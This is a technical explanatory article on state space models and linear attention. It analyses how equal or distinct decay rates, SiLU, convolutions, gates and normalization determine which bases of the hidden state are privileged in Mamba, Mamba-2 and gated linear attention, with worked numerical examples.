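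If we rotate the axes of the tied pair so that the first one points along (1, 2), the write vector becomes (2.24, 0) and the read vector becomes (2.24, −2.24). The second coordinate then stays at zero, so we can remove it. The freedom to rotate creates no real puzzle about meaning in this setting, because the block holds a single number and every coordinate in it is a multiple of that number.

### With several inputs or changing writes, they are not

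In a model like S5, b_i is a row of weights, one for each input, and c_i is a column, one for each output. At lag k, a block contributes the matrix of weights CB aᵏ, where B contains the block's rows and C its columns. A single coordinate can only produce a column times a row, which is a matrix of rank 1. A layer that has to remember two inputs and return each at its own output needs the identity matrix, which has rank 2. Two coordinates can produce it even if they have the same decay. In general, m tied coordinates can produce a matrix of rank m, so all of them can be useful, as long as m doesn't exceed the number of inputs or outputs.

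Changing the write vector from token to token has a similar effect, even with one input and one output. Suppose a state has two coordinates, both with a decay of 0.9. The first token stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0), and the second stores the value 3 under the key (0, 1). The state goes from (5, 0) to (4.5, 3). The query (1, 0) returns 4.5, which is the first value after one step of decay, and the query (0, 1) returns 3.

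With only one coordinate, the keys would be single numbers, k_1 and k_2, and the state would be 4.5k_1 + 3k_2. A query could scale this sum but not separate its terms. Returning the first value alone would require k_2 = 0, but then the second value would be lost. The second coordinate is therefore needed here to retrieve each value separately.

The freedom to rotate also matters for interpretation here. The rotation R from the earlier example turns the state (4.5, 3) into (5.1, −1.8). The answers stay the same if R also rotates the keys and queries, but neither new coordinate alone holds one of the stored values.

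Rochau tested a design that uses equal decays in this way. The design has one decay per head but lets each head write and read several independent values at once. In small models, versions with two or four values did best among the tested designs on the hardest level of a recall task. The gains appeared in versions with other changes, such as gates on the writes, so it is not clear how much the extra values contributed. The extra values didn't lower the loss of language models with about 500 million parameters.

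### How training separates equal decays

Suppose a model stores a separate decay for each coordinate, and two of these decays start out equal. Whether they stay equal depends on their gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each decay changed slightly.

In the time-invariant case with one input and one output, raising a_i by a small amount changes the weight at lag k by that amount times

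c_i b_i k a_iᵏ⁻¹.

The gradient is this multiplied by the effect of each weight on the loss, summed over all lags. If two coordinates have the same decay, only the factor c_i b_i differs between them, so their gradients are c_1 b_1 G and c_2 b_2 G, with the same number G in both.

In the earlier example, the rotation changes these products. Suppose one step of gradient descent adds 0.001 times the product to each decay:

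| | Native coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Products c_i b_i | 3 and 2 | 5.72 and −0.72 |
| Decays before the step | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Decays after the step | 0.903 and 0.902 | 0.9057 and 0.8993 |
| The pair's weight at lag 1, before | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The pair's weight at lag 1, after | 4.513 | 4.533 |

The two models compute the same function before the step but not after it, and the rotated model's weight moves about two and a half times as far as the other's. The decay rates within each model are no longer equal, so applying the rotation that connected the two models would now change the function.

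It is the diagonal format that makes the axes matter. If the model stored a full transition matrix, the gradient for the tied pair would also be a full matrix, with the entry c_i b_j in row i and column j:

| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 3 | 6 |
| row 2 | 1 | 2 |

This matrix rotates with the axes, so gradient descent would take the same step in either basis. A diagonal model keeps only the diagonal entries, 3 and 2, and what it discards depends on the axes. If a model instead stores a single decay for both coordinates, the two decays always stay equal, and the gradient is the sum of the diagonal, which is 5 in every basis.

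The same thing happens in a selective model, where the gradient for a coordinate's decay at one step is the coordinate's old value times the gradient that reaches its new value. Rotating the axes within a block leaves the sum of these products unchanged but changes how it is divided among the coordinates.

Plain gradient descent is therefore enough to favour the native axes here, without Adam, the suspected cause of favoured axes in the residual stream. Adam rescales each update separately, so its first step moves every decay up or down by about the same amount. The native gradients, 3 and 2, have the same sign, so the two decays would still be equal after this step. After rotation the gradients have opposite signs, and the decays would separate immediately.

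Gradients also depend on the choice of coordinates in other kinds of network. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescales the keys and queries of trained transformers in opposite directions, which leaves the predictions unchanged. In one sentiment classifier, this changed which attention heads a gradient-based method pruned, and accuracy after pruning was 50.92% for one version of the model and 94.84% for the other. Kim rescaled transformers rather than rotating the hidden states of SSMs, but write and read vectors form the same kind of pair as keys and queries, so ranking the coordinates of a decay block by their gradients carries the same risk.

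Kim's formulas also show that when a change of basis rotates a pair of factors, their gradients rotate with them. Plain gradient descent on the write and read vectors alone would therefore follow the same path in any rotated basis, so only the separately stored decays distinguish one rotated basis from another.

In S4D, b_i and c_i affect the output only through their product, so fixing every b_i at 1 and training only the c_i doesn't reduce the set of functions the model can compute. Gu and colleagues nevertheless found that training both worked slightly better. It raised accuracy from 84.78% to 85.37% on CIFAR images read pixel by pixel, and from 89.62% to 90.34% on recognizing spoken words.

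### How far apart must two decays be?

Once training makes two decays even slightly different, mixing their hidden-state coordinates breaks the commuting rule. But if the difference is tiny, mixing them may change the output too little to notice.

Cao (2026), in *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences*, measures how similar two decays are by comparing the curves they trace as an input fades. Write p = −ln a for the log-decay, so that an input from s steps ago has faded to e^(−ps). The overlap of two such curves, computed like a cosine similarity, is

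2√(p_i p_j) / (p_i + p_j).

The overlap between two decay curves, exp(−p_i t) and exp(−p_j t), is 2√(p_i p_j)/(p_i + p_j). This is the integral of their product over all lags, 1/(p_i + p_j), divided by the square root of the product of the integrals of their squares, 1/(2p_i) and 1/(2p_j). An overlap of 1 means the curves are identical. For log-decays of 0.10 and 0.11, the overlap is 0.999.

The next table also gives the largest difference between the two curves at any lag, which is easier to relate to a model's output.

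| Decays | Overlap | Largest difference | Lag at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 0.999 and 0.998 | 0.943 | 0.25 | about 690 |
| 0.991 and 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.04 | about 105 |
| 0.901 and 0.900 | above 0.9999 | 0.004 | 9 or 10 |

The last three pairs all differ by 0.001, but the effect of this difference varies by a factor of more than 60 because it depends on the ratio of the log-decays. A decay of 0.999 retains an input about twice as long as a decay of 0.998, whereas 0.991 retains it only about 11% longer than 0.990. Waiting longer doesn't help to tell a close pair apart, because the difference between the two curves shrinks after its peak as both approach zero, even though their ratio keeps growing.

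Nearly equal decays also barely change the direction of a stored vector. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) analyses a two-dimensional state and shows that two unequal real decays gradually turn it towards the axis that decays more slowly, while a common decay preserves angles. With decays of 0.990 and 0.991, the vector (1, 1) loses about 60% of its length over 100 steps but turns by only 3 degrees.

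How much harm would it do to treat such a pair as a block? If we rotate its write and read vectors but leave the decays alone, the weight at lag k changes by

(new c_1 b_1 − old c_1 b_1) × (a_1ᵏ − a_2ᵏ).

With decays of 0.990 and 0.991 and the same products as in the gradient example, the weight at the worst lag falls from 1.82 to 1.71, an error of about 6%. With decays of 0.9 and 0.5, the same mistake would raise the weight at lag 3 from 2.44 to 4.08.

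But the difference between two decays can matter even when their overlap is high. Suppose the products are 25 for the decay of 0.991 and −25 for the decay of 0.990. The weight of the current input is then zero. The weight rises to about 0.97 at a lag of 105 and then falls again, so the pair responds most strongly to the input from about a hundred tokens ago, which neither coordinate could do alone.

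If the write vector is (5, 5) and the read vector (5, −5), our rotation turns the products into −7 and 7. The peak of 0.97 becomes a trough of −0.27. Treating this pair as a block would destroy its function, even though the overlap is 0.999. Deciding whether to treat a pair as a block therefore requires considering the sizes of the write and read weights as well as the decays.

The overlap can also be too low, because the integral covers infinitely many lags while texts have finite length. Log-decays of 0.00001 and 0.000001 have an overlap of only 0.57, but after 2,048 tokens the first has reduced an input to 0.98 of its original size and the second to 0.998. On texts of that length, the two coordinates are almost interchangeable unless the model reads them with large opposite weights.

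### Do trained decays crowd together?

Some decays are close together before training begins. Cao proves that if N log-decays start at independent random positions in a fixed range, the expected gap between the closest two shrinks at least as fast as 1/N². For 128 values drawn uniformly at random from a range of length 1, the average gap is about 0.008, but the expected smallest gap is about 0.00006. As in the birthday problem, there are so many pairs that at least one is almost certain to be close.

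Cao gives S5 as an example of a model with random log-decays, which is only partly right. S5 draws its step sizes at random but takes its eigenvalues from HiPPO-N. Since these eigenvalues all have the same real part, the step sizes determine how fast each coordinate shrinks. Coordinates with similar step sizes can still turn at different speeds.

A newly initialized Mamba channel has the values −1, −2, …, −16, which are all different, but its fastest-fading coordinates are already close to forming a block. By Cao's measure, coordinates 1 and 2 start with an overlap of 0.943, and coordinates 15 and 16 with 0.9995. Cao credits even spacing with avoiding the very small gaps that can occur between random values, but by the same measure it does not prevent near-duplicates.

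Das and Zhu make the most direct claim about decays after training. In *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, they argue that learned decays in models such as Mamba collapse into a narrow range, which leaves the model with too few timescales. Their remedy, polarization, fixes one coordinate's decay so that it never forgets and another's so that it forgets immediately, while training sets the rest. Mamba models with this change were substantially better at recalling associations from long texts. This improvement would be expected if the decays had been too similar, but a permanent memory channel might also help a model whose other decays were well spread.

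Cao keeps the decays from becoming equal, though they can still come close, by having the model learn one starting value and a series of positive gaps instead of N independent values. Cao combined this with a second change, which lengthens the model's memory as the text grows, and trained small models to recall pairs of items from sequences of 512 tokens. On sequences eight times as long, with eight times as many pairs, the accuracy of a medium-sized version of RWKV-7 rose from 9.5% to 28.5%. The comparison doesn't separate the two changes, so the better spacing may account for only some of the gain. In Mamba-2, where all of a head shares one decay, the method spaces out the decays of different heads but creates no preferred axes within a head.

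Decays in a narrow range can still have very different timescales. *SpectralGuard* states that the slowest decay in a trained SSM is typically between 0.95 and 0.99. The log-decays at these two endpoints differ by a factor of five. An input takes about 20 steps to fade to 37% at a decay of 0.95, and about 100 steps at 0.99. The overlap between the two decays is 0.74, so they are far from tied. A histogram of decays can therefore look crowded even when the timescales are well spread. A histogram of log-decays on a logarithmic scale would show the spread more clearly.

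Compression experiments show that trained states can be highly redundant. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) trained Mamba to classify film reviews and removed state dimensions during training. The state shrank from 128 dimensions to about 12 on average, although each reduction kept at least 99.99% of the state's energy, as the method measures it. Near-duplicate decays could cause this redundancy, but it could also come from write vectors that rarely point in some directions. State size had little effect on accuracy in this task to begin with, so a model that needs more memory might have less redundancy.

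Gu and colleagues ran a more controlled test of coordinates that start out too similar. They multiplied the imaginary parts in S4D-Lin by 0.01. The coordinates then rotate at almost the same speed and still all decay at the same rate. Accuracy on the CIFAR images fell by 7.27 percentage points. Multiplying by 100 instead, which spreads the speeds out, lowered accuracy by 7.91 points, so poor starting values can reduce accuracy in more than one way. The first result still suggests that training could not fully undo the initial similarity, even though gradient descent can separate coordinates that start out equal.

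Anyone with access to a trained Mamba model can check each channel for coordinates with nearly equal decay rates. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) explains that the model stores the logarithm of each coordinate's base rate. The log-decay on a given token is the base rate times the step size. All the coordinates in a channel share a step size, so it cancels out of the ratio of their log-decays. Two coordinates with base rates of 1.0 and 1.1 therefore have an overlap of 0.999 whether the channel is forgetting quickly or slowly. Comparing coordinates from different channels also requires the step sizes, so the overlap can vary from one text to the next.

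## Mamba-2, where one decay serves a whole head

Mamba-2 stores one decay for each head and multiplies the head's whole state by it, so every head is a single decay block before and after training.

Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, write the update of one head as

H_t = a_t H_(t-1) + x_t B_tᵀ,  y_t = H_t C_t,

plus a skip term, which comes up below. The state H_t is a matrix with P rows and N columns. In the language of linear attention, B_t is the key, C_t the query and x_t the value, so the columns of H_t form the key axis and the rows form the value axis. The decay a_t is a single number between 0 and 1.

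N is 128 in the five released models that Shang and colleagues examined. The *Mamba* repository on GitHub lists the models' widths, which each layer doubles internally. Dividing the doubled width by the number of heads gives P = 64 for every model, so one decay applies to 64 × 128 = 8,192 numbers.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Decays per token | Numbers in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
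| 130M | 24 | 24 | 576 | 4.7 million |
| 370M | 48 | 32 | 1,536 | 12.6 million |
| 780M | 48 | 48 | 2,304 | 18.9 million |
| 1.3B | 48 | 64 | 3,072 | 25.2 million |
| 2.7B | 64 | 80 | 5,120 | 41.9 million |

The layer's code in Hugging Face's model library, *Mamba2-7B / modeling_mamba2.py* (2024), stores one negative number A per head and copies it to all the positions in the head's state. In each head, a_t is exp(Δ_t A), as in the original Mamba, and the code also multiplies the write vector by the step size Δ_t.

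### Why a single decay makes the layer faster

The original Mamba gives every channel its own list of decays. The weight of an input from step s in the output at step t is then a sum of N terms, one per state coordinate, and a different product of decays shrinks each term. If all the coordinates have the same decay, the product is the same in every term and factors out:

C_tᵀ A_t … A_(s+1) B_s = (a_t … a_(s+1)) × C_tᵀB_s.

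Suppose three tokens have the write vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the decay is 0.9 at the second token and 0.5 at the third. If the third token reads with (2, 1), its dot products with the write vectors are 2, 1 and 3. The decays multiply these by 0.45, 0.5 and 1, so the weights are 0.9, 0.5 and 3.

For a longer text, put the read vectors in the rows of a matrix C and the write vectors in the rows of a matrix B. One matrix multiplication, CBᵀ, then gives all the dot products at once. The products of decays form a second matrix, L, which in the example is

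| | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| output 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| output 3 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry, and the result by the matrix X of inputs, gives all the outputs:

Y = (L ∘ CBᵀ) X.

This is linear attention with L as the mask. The usual mask contains only ones and zeros and hides future tokens, whereas L also gives older tokens less weight. Dao and Gu call the equivalence between the recurrence and this masked product "state space duality".

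Dao and Gu restricted the transition to a scalar times the identity because GPUs have circuits specialized for matrix multiplication, which Mamba's recurrence can't use. The masked product can use them, but its size grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba-2 therefore applies it within short chunks and passes the state from each chunk to the next. They report that this runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba's optimized code and allows a state at least eight times as large with little slowdown.

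Sharing the decay makes the model somewhat less flexible, though the published comparisons don't show a clear loss in performance. The 2.7B Mamba-2 model has a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 6.09 on the Pile, a large collection of texts, against 6.22 for the Mamba model of similar size. Mamba-2 also has a larger state, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared decay. On a recall task, Mamba-2 did better than Mamba even when both had 16 state coordinates, and Dao and Gu were not sure which of the changes was responsible.

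The duality does not require a shared decay. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Structured State-Space Duality*, extend it to transitions with N separate decays and prove that training computation grows at the same rate as in the scalar case. But each coordinate then needs its own mask, applied before summing over the coordinates, so a single multiplication CBᵀ is no longer enough. Mamba-2 thus shares the decay to suit the hardware, and the freedom to rotate the state is a side effect.

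### Every basis of the key axis gives the same outputs

Since the whole head is one decay block, the commuting rule allows any invertible N-by-N matrix M on the key axis. Replacing every B_t with MB_t and every C_t with M⁻ᵀC_t (M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse) leaves each dot product C_tᵀB_s unchanged, because M⁻¹ and M cancel. CBᵀ therefore stays the same, and L does not depend on M, so the outputs do not change even though the state becomes H_tMᵀ.

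For N = 128, M has 128² = 16,384 free entries. If M has to be a rotation, it has 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 free angles, but it would have none if the 128 decays were all distinct.

Heads that use the same B_t and C_t must also share M, so their states cannot be rotated independently. In Mamba-2's standard design, this applies to all the heads of a layer. Using different bases in two heads would require two versions of B_t, but the layer computes only one. Each head multiplies the write vector by its own step size, but this is a single number, so it commutes with M. The 80 heads in a layer of the largest model therefore share one set of 8,128 angles. A variant divides the heads into groups, each with its own B_t and C_t.

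The sharing also makes coordinates comparable across heads. Key channel 17 receives the same entry of the same write vector in every head of a group, apart from the step size. It can therefore be compared between these heads even if nothing distinguishes it from other directions within a head. After a change of basis, channel 17 would be a different direction, but still the same one in every head of the group.

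Mamba-3 rotates pairs of coordinates by input-dependent angles, and these rotations, which *Mamba-3 Part 2* derives, restrict the free transformations again. If 64 pairs turn by different angles, the number of free angles falls from 8,128 to 64, one per pair.

### The value axis, where the output changes too

Replacing x_t with Vx_t, where V is any invertible P-by-P matrix, changes the state to VH_t and the output to Vy_t, because a_t is a single number. A later part of the layer has to reverse this change of basis on the value axis because it appears in the output, whereas a change of basis on the key axis cancels inside the head. For example, if V is the earlier rotation R, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), a query that used to return the value (5, 2) returns (4.6, −2.8).

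Each head has its own inputs and outputs, so each head can have its own V. Under the commuting rule, V cannot mix the channels of two heads, because their decays differ. For P = 64, V has 4,096 free entries, or 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 angles if it must be a rotation.

This freedom exists whenever the value channels of a head share their transition and their write and read vectors, even if each key channel has its own decay instead of sharing one scalar. The original Mamba lacks it because each of its channels has its own decays, which makes every channel a head with P = 1.

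### The steps around the recurrence

So far B_t, C_t and x_t have been given, and y_t has been the end of the calculation. In the full layer, they connect to other components. Hugging Face's code carries out these steps for each token:

1. A linear projection computes x_t, B_t, C_t, a gate z_t and the step sizes from the layer's input.
2. A convolution replaces each channel of x, B and C with a weighted sum of that channel's values at the current and most recent tokens, usually four in all. Every channel has its own weights.
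3. The function SiLU acts on each of these channels separately.
4. The recurrence runs, and the layer adds D x_t, the skip term, to its output.
5. The layer multiplies each output channel by SiLU of the matching gate entry and then normalizes the result.
6. A second linear projection produces the layer's output.

The layer equations in Dao and Gu's discussion of splitting the model across GPUs apply the convolution to x alone, but the code applies both the convolution and SiLU to B and C as well.

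A step is compatible with a change of basis if it can reproduce the change using different weights in the same format. Linear projections are compatible with any invertible matrix, because one can multiply the matrix into their weights.

### The convolution allows permutations and rescaling

Suppose two key channels carry the numbers p_t and q_t before the convolution. The first channel's weights copy the current token, and the second channel's weights copy the previous one, so the result is (p_t, q_(t-1)). Rotating this by R requires a first coordinate of

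0.6 p_t + 0.8 q_(t-1).

Mixing p and q before the convolution can't produce a channel that takes p from the current token and q from the previous one, because the convolution applies the same weights to both p and q in a mixed channel.

A similar commuting rule applies to the convolution, which multiplies the channels by a diagonal matrix at each delay, just as the recurrence does at each step. Two channels can be mixed if their lists of weights are equal, or proportional, since the projection can absorb a constant factor. There is no general reason for training to make the weights equal or proportional.

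If no two channels have proportional weights, the channels can still be permuted, provided that their weights move with them, and any single channel can still be rescaled, including by −1. Rotations that mix channels are no longer allowed.

### SiLU leaves only permutations

SiLU is the function x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). It is close to x for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones, and it never falls below about −0.28.

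If the convolution produces (2, 1) in two write channels, SiLU turns this into (1.76, 0.73). Rotating the result by R gives (1.64, −0.97). SiLU cannot return −0.97 for any input, so no projection or convolution weights could make the layer write this vector.

Rotating the weights before SiLU would change what the model computes. For example, if two write channels hold (2, 1) before SiLU, a rotation can turn them into (2, −1), which SiLU maps to (1.76, −0.27). If the two read channels hold (1, 2) before SiLU and are rotated the same way, the dot product of the read and write vectors rises from 2.58 to 3.42.

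Sign flips fail for the same reason. The recurrence allows the signs of B_17 and C_17 to be reversed together, because their product stays the same. But if B_17 is 1.76, the layer can't produce −1.76. Reversing the signs of the weights before SiLU changes its input from 2 to −2, and its output from 1.76 to −0.24. Rescaling also fails, because doubling an input of 1 gives an output of 1.76, while doubling the output gives 1.46. Permutations still work because SiLU is the same function in every channel.

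Renumbering the key channels is the only change of basis compatible with SiLU, whatever the weights. After a linear change of basis, each new coordinate is a sum of terms that each depend on one old channel. SiLU of a mixture of two channels is not such a sum, because the function is curved, so each new coordinate must come from a single old channel. The new coordinate and the old channel must also have the same lowest value, −0.28, so the scaling factor between them must be 1. SiLU therefore fixes all 8,128 angles that the recurrence leaves free.

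Dao and Gu treat the function applied to B and C as an adjustable setting, with SiLU as the default. They tried several alternatives from work on linear attention, but none brought enough improvement to replace it. Without any function, sign flips and rescaling would become possible again, but the convolution would still prevent most rotations.

In the original Mamba layer, as Dao and Gu describe it, the convolution comes first, and a linear projection then computes B_t and C_t directly before the recurrence. That projection could absorb any M, but the distinct decays rule out nearly all of them. In Mamba-2, the decays allow every M, and the restriction comes instead from the steps before the recurrence, which few choices of M satisfy. Dao and Gu moved the projection to the start of the layer so that GPUs sharing a layer combine their results only once instead of twice. As with the shared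 decay, the effect on the axes was a by-product of making the model faster.

### A rotation needs an extra matrix at run time

Running a rotated Mamba-2 exactly requires inserting the rotation between SiLU and the recurrence, where the original layer has no matrix. Shang and colleagues do this in a method that shrinks the state by rotating it and then dropping some of the new coordinates. Their code multiplies B_t and C_t by the added matrix at every token.

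The added work is small. Keeping all 128 coordinates requires 2 × 128² = 32,768 extra multiplications per token in each layer. Updating and reading the state already takes about three multiplications for each number in it, or nearly two million per token in each layer of the largest model. Shang and colleagues found that processing a prompt took 0.6 to 0.8% longer.

They suggest that a little further training might fold the rotation into the projection, which would remove the extra matrix. The resulting model could only approximate the original, because SiLU cannot produce most rotated vectors.

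### Skip term, gate and normalization

Any change of basis on the key axis cancels when H_tC_t is summed over the key channels, so the steps after the recurrence have no effect on that axis. On the value axis, the transformed output Vy_t still passes through all of those steps.

The skip term allows every V. Hugging Face's code uses one number D per head, and

Vy_t + D(Vx_t) = V(y_t + Dx_t).

Shang and colleagues write D as a vector with one entry per channel. If those entries could differ, V would have to commute with them, just as M has to commute with distinct decays. The code uses a single number for D, so this restriction doesn't apply.

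The gate leaves less freedom to transform the output channels. Suppose the output is (5, 2) and the gate multiplies the first channel by 1 and the second by 0. The result is (5, 0). If we first rotate the output by R, we get (4.6, −2.8), which the gate reduces to (4.6, 0). Rotating back gives (2.76, 3.68) instead of (5, 0). Because the gate's entries vary separately from token to token, a fixed V can only permute or rescale the channels. Rescaling includes sign flips, since multiplying a channel by −1 has the same effect before the gate as after it.

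The normalization step divides the gated output by its root mean square, taken over the channels of all the heads together (5,120 in the largest model). As with normalized keys, rotations and reflections are still allowed, but rescaling is not. Rescaling one channel would change the size of every other channel by an amount that depends on the token, so no fixed weight could correct it.

After the division, the layer multiplies each channel by its own learned weight. These weights don't restrict V any further, because the output projection comes next and can absorb them together with any fixed matrix.

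The gate and the normalization together allow only permutations and sign flips. But x_t, like B_t and C_t, has already passed through SiLU, which rules out the sign flips.

| Component | Key axis | Value axis |
|---|---|---|
| First projection | any invertible matrix | any invertible matrix |
| Convolution, if no two channels have proportional weights | permutations and rescaling | permutations and rescaling |
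| SiLU on x, B and C | permutations | permutations |
| Recurrence | any invertible matrix, shared within a group of heads | any invertible matrix, separate for each head |
| Skip term | no effect | any invertible matrix |
| Gate | no effect | permutations and rescaling |
| Normalization | no effect | rotations and reflections, including permutations |
| Output projection | no effect | any invertible matrix |
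| Whole layer | permutations | permutations |

### Two answers about the key axis

The recurrence in Mamba-2 has no privileged basis. Once the layer has computed B_t and C_t, the state can be stored in any coordinates without changing the outputs. Shang and colleagues confirmed on released models that a full-size change of basis does not change perplexity. Every direction in a head's state decays at the same rate, so a coordinate's decay gives no reason to treat it as a separate memory.

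The layer that feeds the recurrence does have a privileged basis. In native coordinates, B_17 is the SiLU of a single weighted combination of the layer's last four inputs. A direction halfway between coordinates 17 and 18 receives a sum of two such functions, and a random direction receives a sum of 128. Native axes are also asymmetric, because a write along one, before scaling by the step size, can have any positive size but cannot go below −0.28.

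We can therefore reasonably ask which inputs make the layer write to or read from coordinate 17. As with any privileged basis, the answer may not be simple.

The architecture also doesn't determine how strongly the native axes stand out. SiLU is close to x/2 for inputs near zero (within about 5% between −0.1 and 0.1) and close to x for large positive inputs. If all the channels stayed in one of these ranges, rotating before SiLU would give nearly the same result as rotating after it. The convolution would then be the main source of differences between the channels, and those differences would be small if the channels' weights were similar. Only measurements on a trained model can show how much a rotation before these steps would change the output.

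## Gated linear attention and its relatives, with one decay or many

*Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives every key channel its own decay, which the layer computes from the current token. The recurrence therefore treats the key channels differently from other directions in the state. Short descriptions of gated linear attention often give each head a single decay, which would make the recurrence the same as Mamba-2's. For example, *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) introduces the forget gate as one number that multiplies the whole state, although a table in its appendix has the full version.

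### The update and its gates

Yang and colleagues write the update of one head as

S_t = Diag(α_t) S_(t-1) + k_tᵀ v_t,  o_t = q_t S_t.

Here the key k_t, value v_t and query q_t are row vectors. Each row of the state corresponds to a key channel and each column to a value channel, which is the transpose of the layout used so far. The vector α_t contains one decay per key channel, and Diag(α_t) multiplies each row of the state by its own decay.

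The decays come from the layer's input x_t:

α_t = σ(x_t W¹ W² + b)^(1/16).

W¹ reduces the input to 16 numbers, W² expands these to one number per key channel, and b adds a constant to each. The sigmoid function σ then maps every result to a value between 0 and 1. In a model of width 2,048, W¹ and W² together have about 49,000 weights, while a single full matrix would need 2.1 million. The exponent 1/16 moves the decays towards 1, so the layer forgets more slowly. If the projection gives 0, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the decay is 0.958. Results of −2 and 2 give decays of 0.876 and 0.992.

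All the decays depend on the same 16 numbers, but two channels have the same decay on every token only if their columns of W² and their entries of b are the same, assuming the 16 numbers can vary independently.

Yang and colleagues also tried a gate with a second list of decays, one for each column of the hidden state. In preliminary experiments it improved the model only marginally, so they left it out. Without column decays, the value axis can still be rotated freely.

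### Mixing the columns and mixing the rows

A head with two key channels and two value channels might have decays of 0.9 and 0.5 and a state with the rows (10, 20) and (30, 40). One step of decay turns the rows into (9, 18) and (15, 20).

Replacing the two columns with their sum and their difference changes the rows of the original state to (30, −10) and (70, −10). The same decays turn these rows into (27, −9) and (35, −5), which are the sums and differences of the decayed columns (9 + 18 = 27, for example), so the update still works. Any invertible matrix can mix the entries in a row because they all share a decay.

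Replacing the two rows with their sum and difference gives (40, 60) and (−20, −20). Applying the decays 0.9 and 0.5 to these gives (36, 54) and (−10, −10), but the correct sum and difference are (24, 38) and (−6, −2). As before, the correct values require off-diagonal entries, which a list of decays cannot represent.

If two rows of the state both had a decay of 0.9, they could be mixed. A scalar gate gives every key channel the same decay, so only a version of gated linear attention with a scalar gate lets all the key channels be mixed freely. In the published version, each key channel can still be rescaled, but two can be mixed only if their decays are always equal.

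With four heads and a width of 2,048, each head has 256 key channels and 512 value channels. A scalar gate would leave 32,640 free rotation angles on the key axis, while separate decays leave none.

Row 17 of such a state can be interpreted on its own because it is the only part that fades at channel 17's decay rate. But nothing in the recurrence justifies interpreting the row's 512 numbers individually.

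### Why rescaling within a chunk does not free the state

The code that trains these models seems to offer a way around the decays because, as mentioned earlier, it moves them into the keys and queries within each chunk of text. Let b_t be the product of the decays from the start of the chunk to token t, taken separately for each key channel. Token t then reads token s with a weight equal to the dot product of

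q_t × b_t and k_s / b_s,

where the multiplication and division work channel by channel.

Suppose the decays are 0.9 and 0.5 at both tokens of a two-token chunk, so the cumulative decays are b_1 = (0.9, 0.5) and b_2 = (0.81, 0.25). If the first token's key is (1, 1), dividing it by b_1 gives about (1.11, 2). If the second token's query is also (1, 1), multiplying it by b_2 gives (0.81, 0.25). The dot product of the rescaled vectors is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, the correct weight after one step of decay. Because the weight is now an ordinary dot product, applying the same rotation to both vectors doesn't change it. The earlier rotation R turns them into about (2.27, 0.31) and (0.69, −0.50), and their dot product is still 1.4.

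At the end of the chunk, however, the algorithm multiplies the first row of the old state by 0.81 and the second by 0.25 before adding the chunk's writes. If the code stored the state in the rotated axes, these factors would become a matrix with off-diagonal entries of −0.27. The code therefore keeps the state it passes between chunks in its native coordinates.

The same is true of designs that erase as well as decay. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) absorbs the decays within each chunk but still multiplies the carried state by a separate factor for each key channel. Continuing the rescaling across the whole text would remove this multiplication, but it would amount to the input-dependent change of basis discussed earlier and have the same problems.

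One drawback of separate decays is the extra work needed when the divided keys become extremely large, which can happen even within a chunk. Yang and colleagues split each chunk into smaller pieces. They compute the weights between tokens in the same piece from logarithms in full precision. For tokens in different pieces, they can use half-precision matrix multiplication, which is roughly 16 times faster on an A100 GPU's specialized circuits than on its ordinary ones.

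### When a rotation folds into the weights

Yang and colleagues compute keys and queries as linear projections, x_tW_K and x_tW_Q, with no convolution or activation function. The weights can therefore absorb a change of basis M on the key axis exactly, with W_KM replacing W_K and W_QM⁻ᵀ replacing W_Q.

For comparison, they also trained a version with a scalar gate, in which one could rotate the key axis of any head by changing only these weights. The rotated model would have the same format and, apart from rounding, the same outputs, and it would need no extra matrix at run time. Plain linear attention has the same freedom if its keys and queries are linear. The architecture of these models gives no individual key channel a meaning of its own.

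The published layer lacks this freedom. Like the original Mamba, it has projections that could absorb a rotation, but its decays rule one out.

Rescaling is still possible in the published layer, though training may favour certain scales. Bento and Seabra (2026) point out in *Gauge Quant* that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly during training, is unaffected by rotations but can be affected by other linear maps. If a channel's column in W_K has length 4 and its column in W_Q has length 1, their squared lengths add up to 17. Rescaling both to length 2 lowers the sum to 8. Weight decay therefore favours keys and queries of similar size, though the effect is probably slight at the setting of 0.01 that Yang and colleagues used.

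On the value axis, the restrictions on rotation come after the recurrence. Bento and Seabra show that a softmax transformer can absorb a rotation of the values exactly, because only linear steps separate the value projection from the output projection. Gated linear attention has two nonlinear steps between these projections. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of each head's output over its channels and divides by the standard deviation. A token-dependent gate then multiplies each channel.

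As in Mamba-2, the gate rules out mixing the channels. LayerNorm also rules out rescaling a single channel or flipping its sign, because that would change the mean and so affect all the other channels. The only changes still allowed are renumbering the channels and rescaling all of them together. The full layer thus has preferred axes for values, even though its recurrence does not.

### Rotary positions

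Some designs rotate the keys and queries. Rotary position encoding turns pairs of channels by angles proportional to the token's position, so that the dot product of a query and a key depends on how far apart their tokens are. Yang and colleagues note that RetNet combines rotary encoding with a fixed scalar decay for each head.

RetNet's recurrence allows any change of basis on the key axis, but its projections can absorb one only if it commutes with the rotary turns. Bento and Seabra derive the same condition for softmax transformers and find that only a separate rotation within each pair remains. With 128 key channels, this leaves 64 free angles, as in Mamba-3. (Linear maps that are not rotations can also rescale each pair as a whole.)

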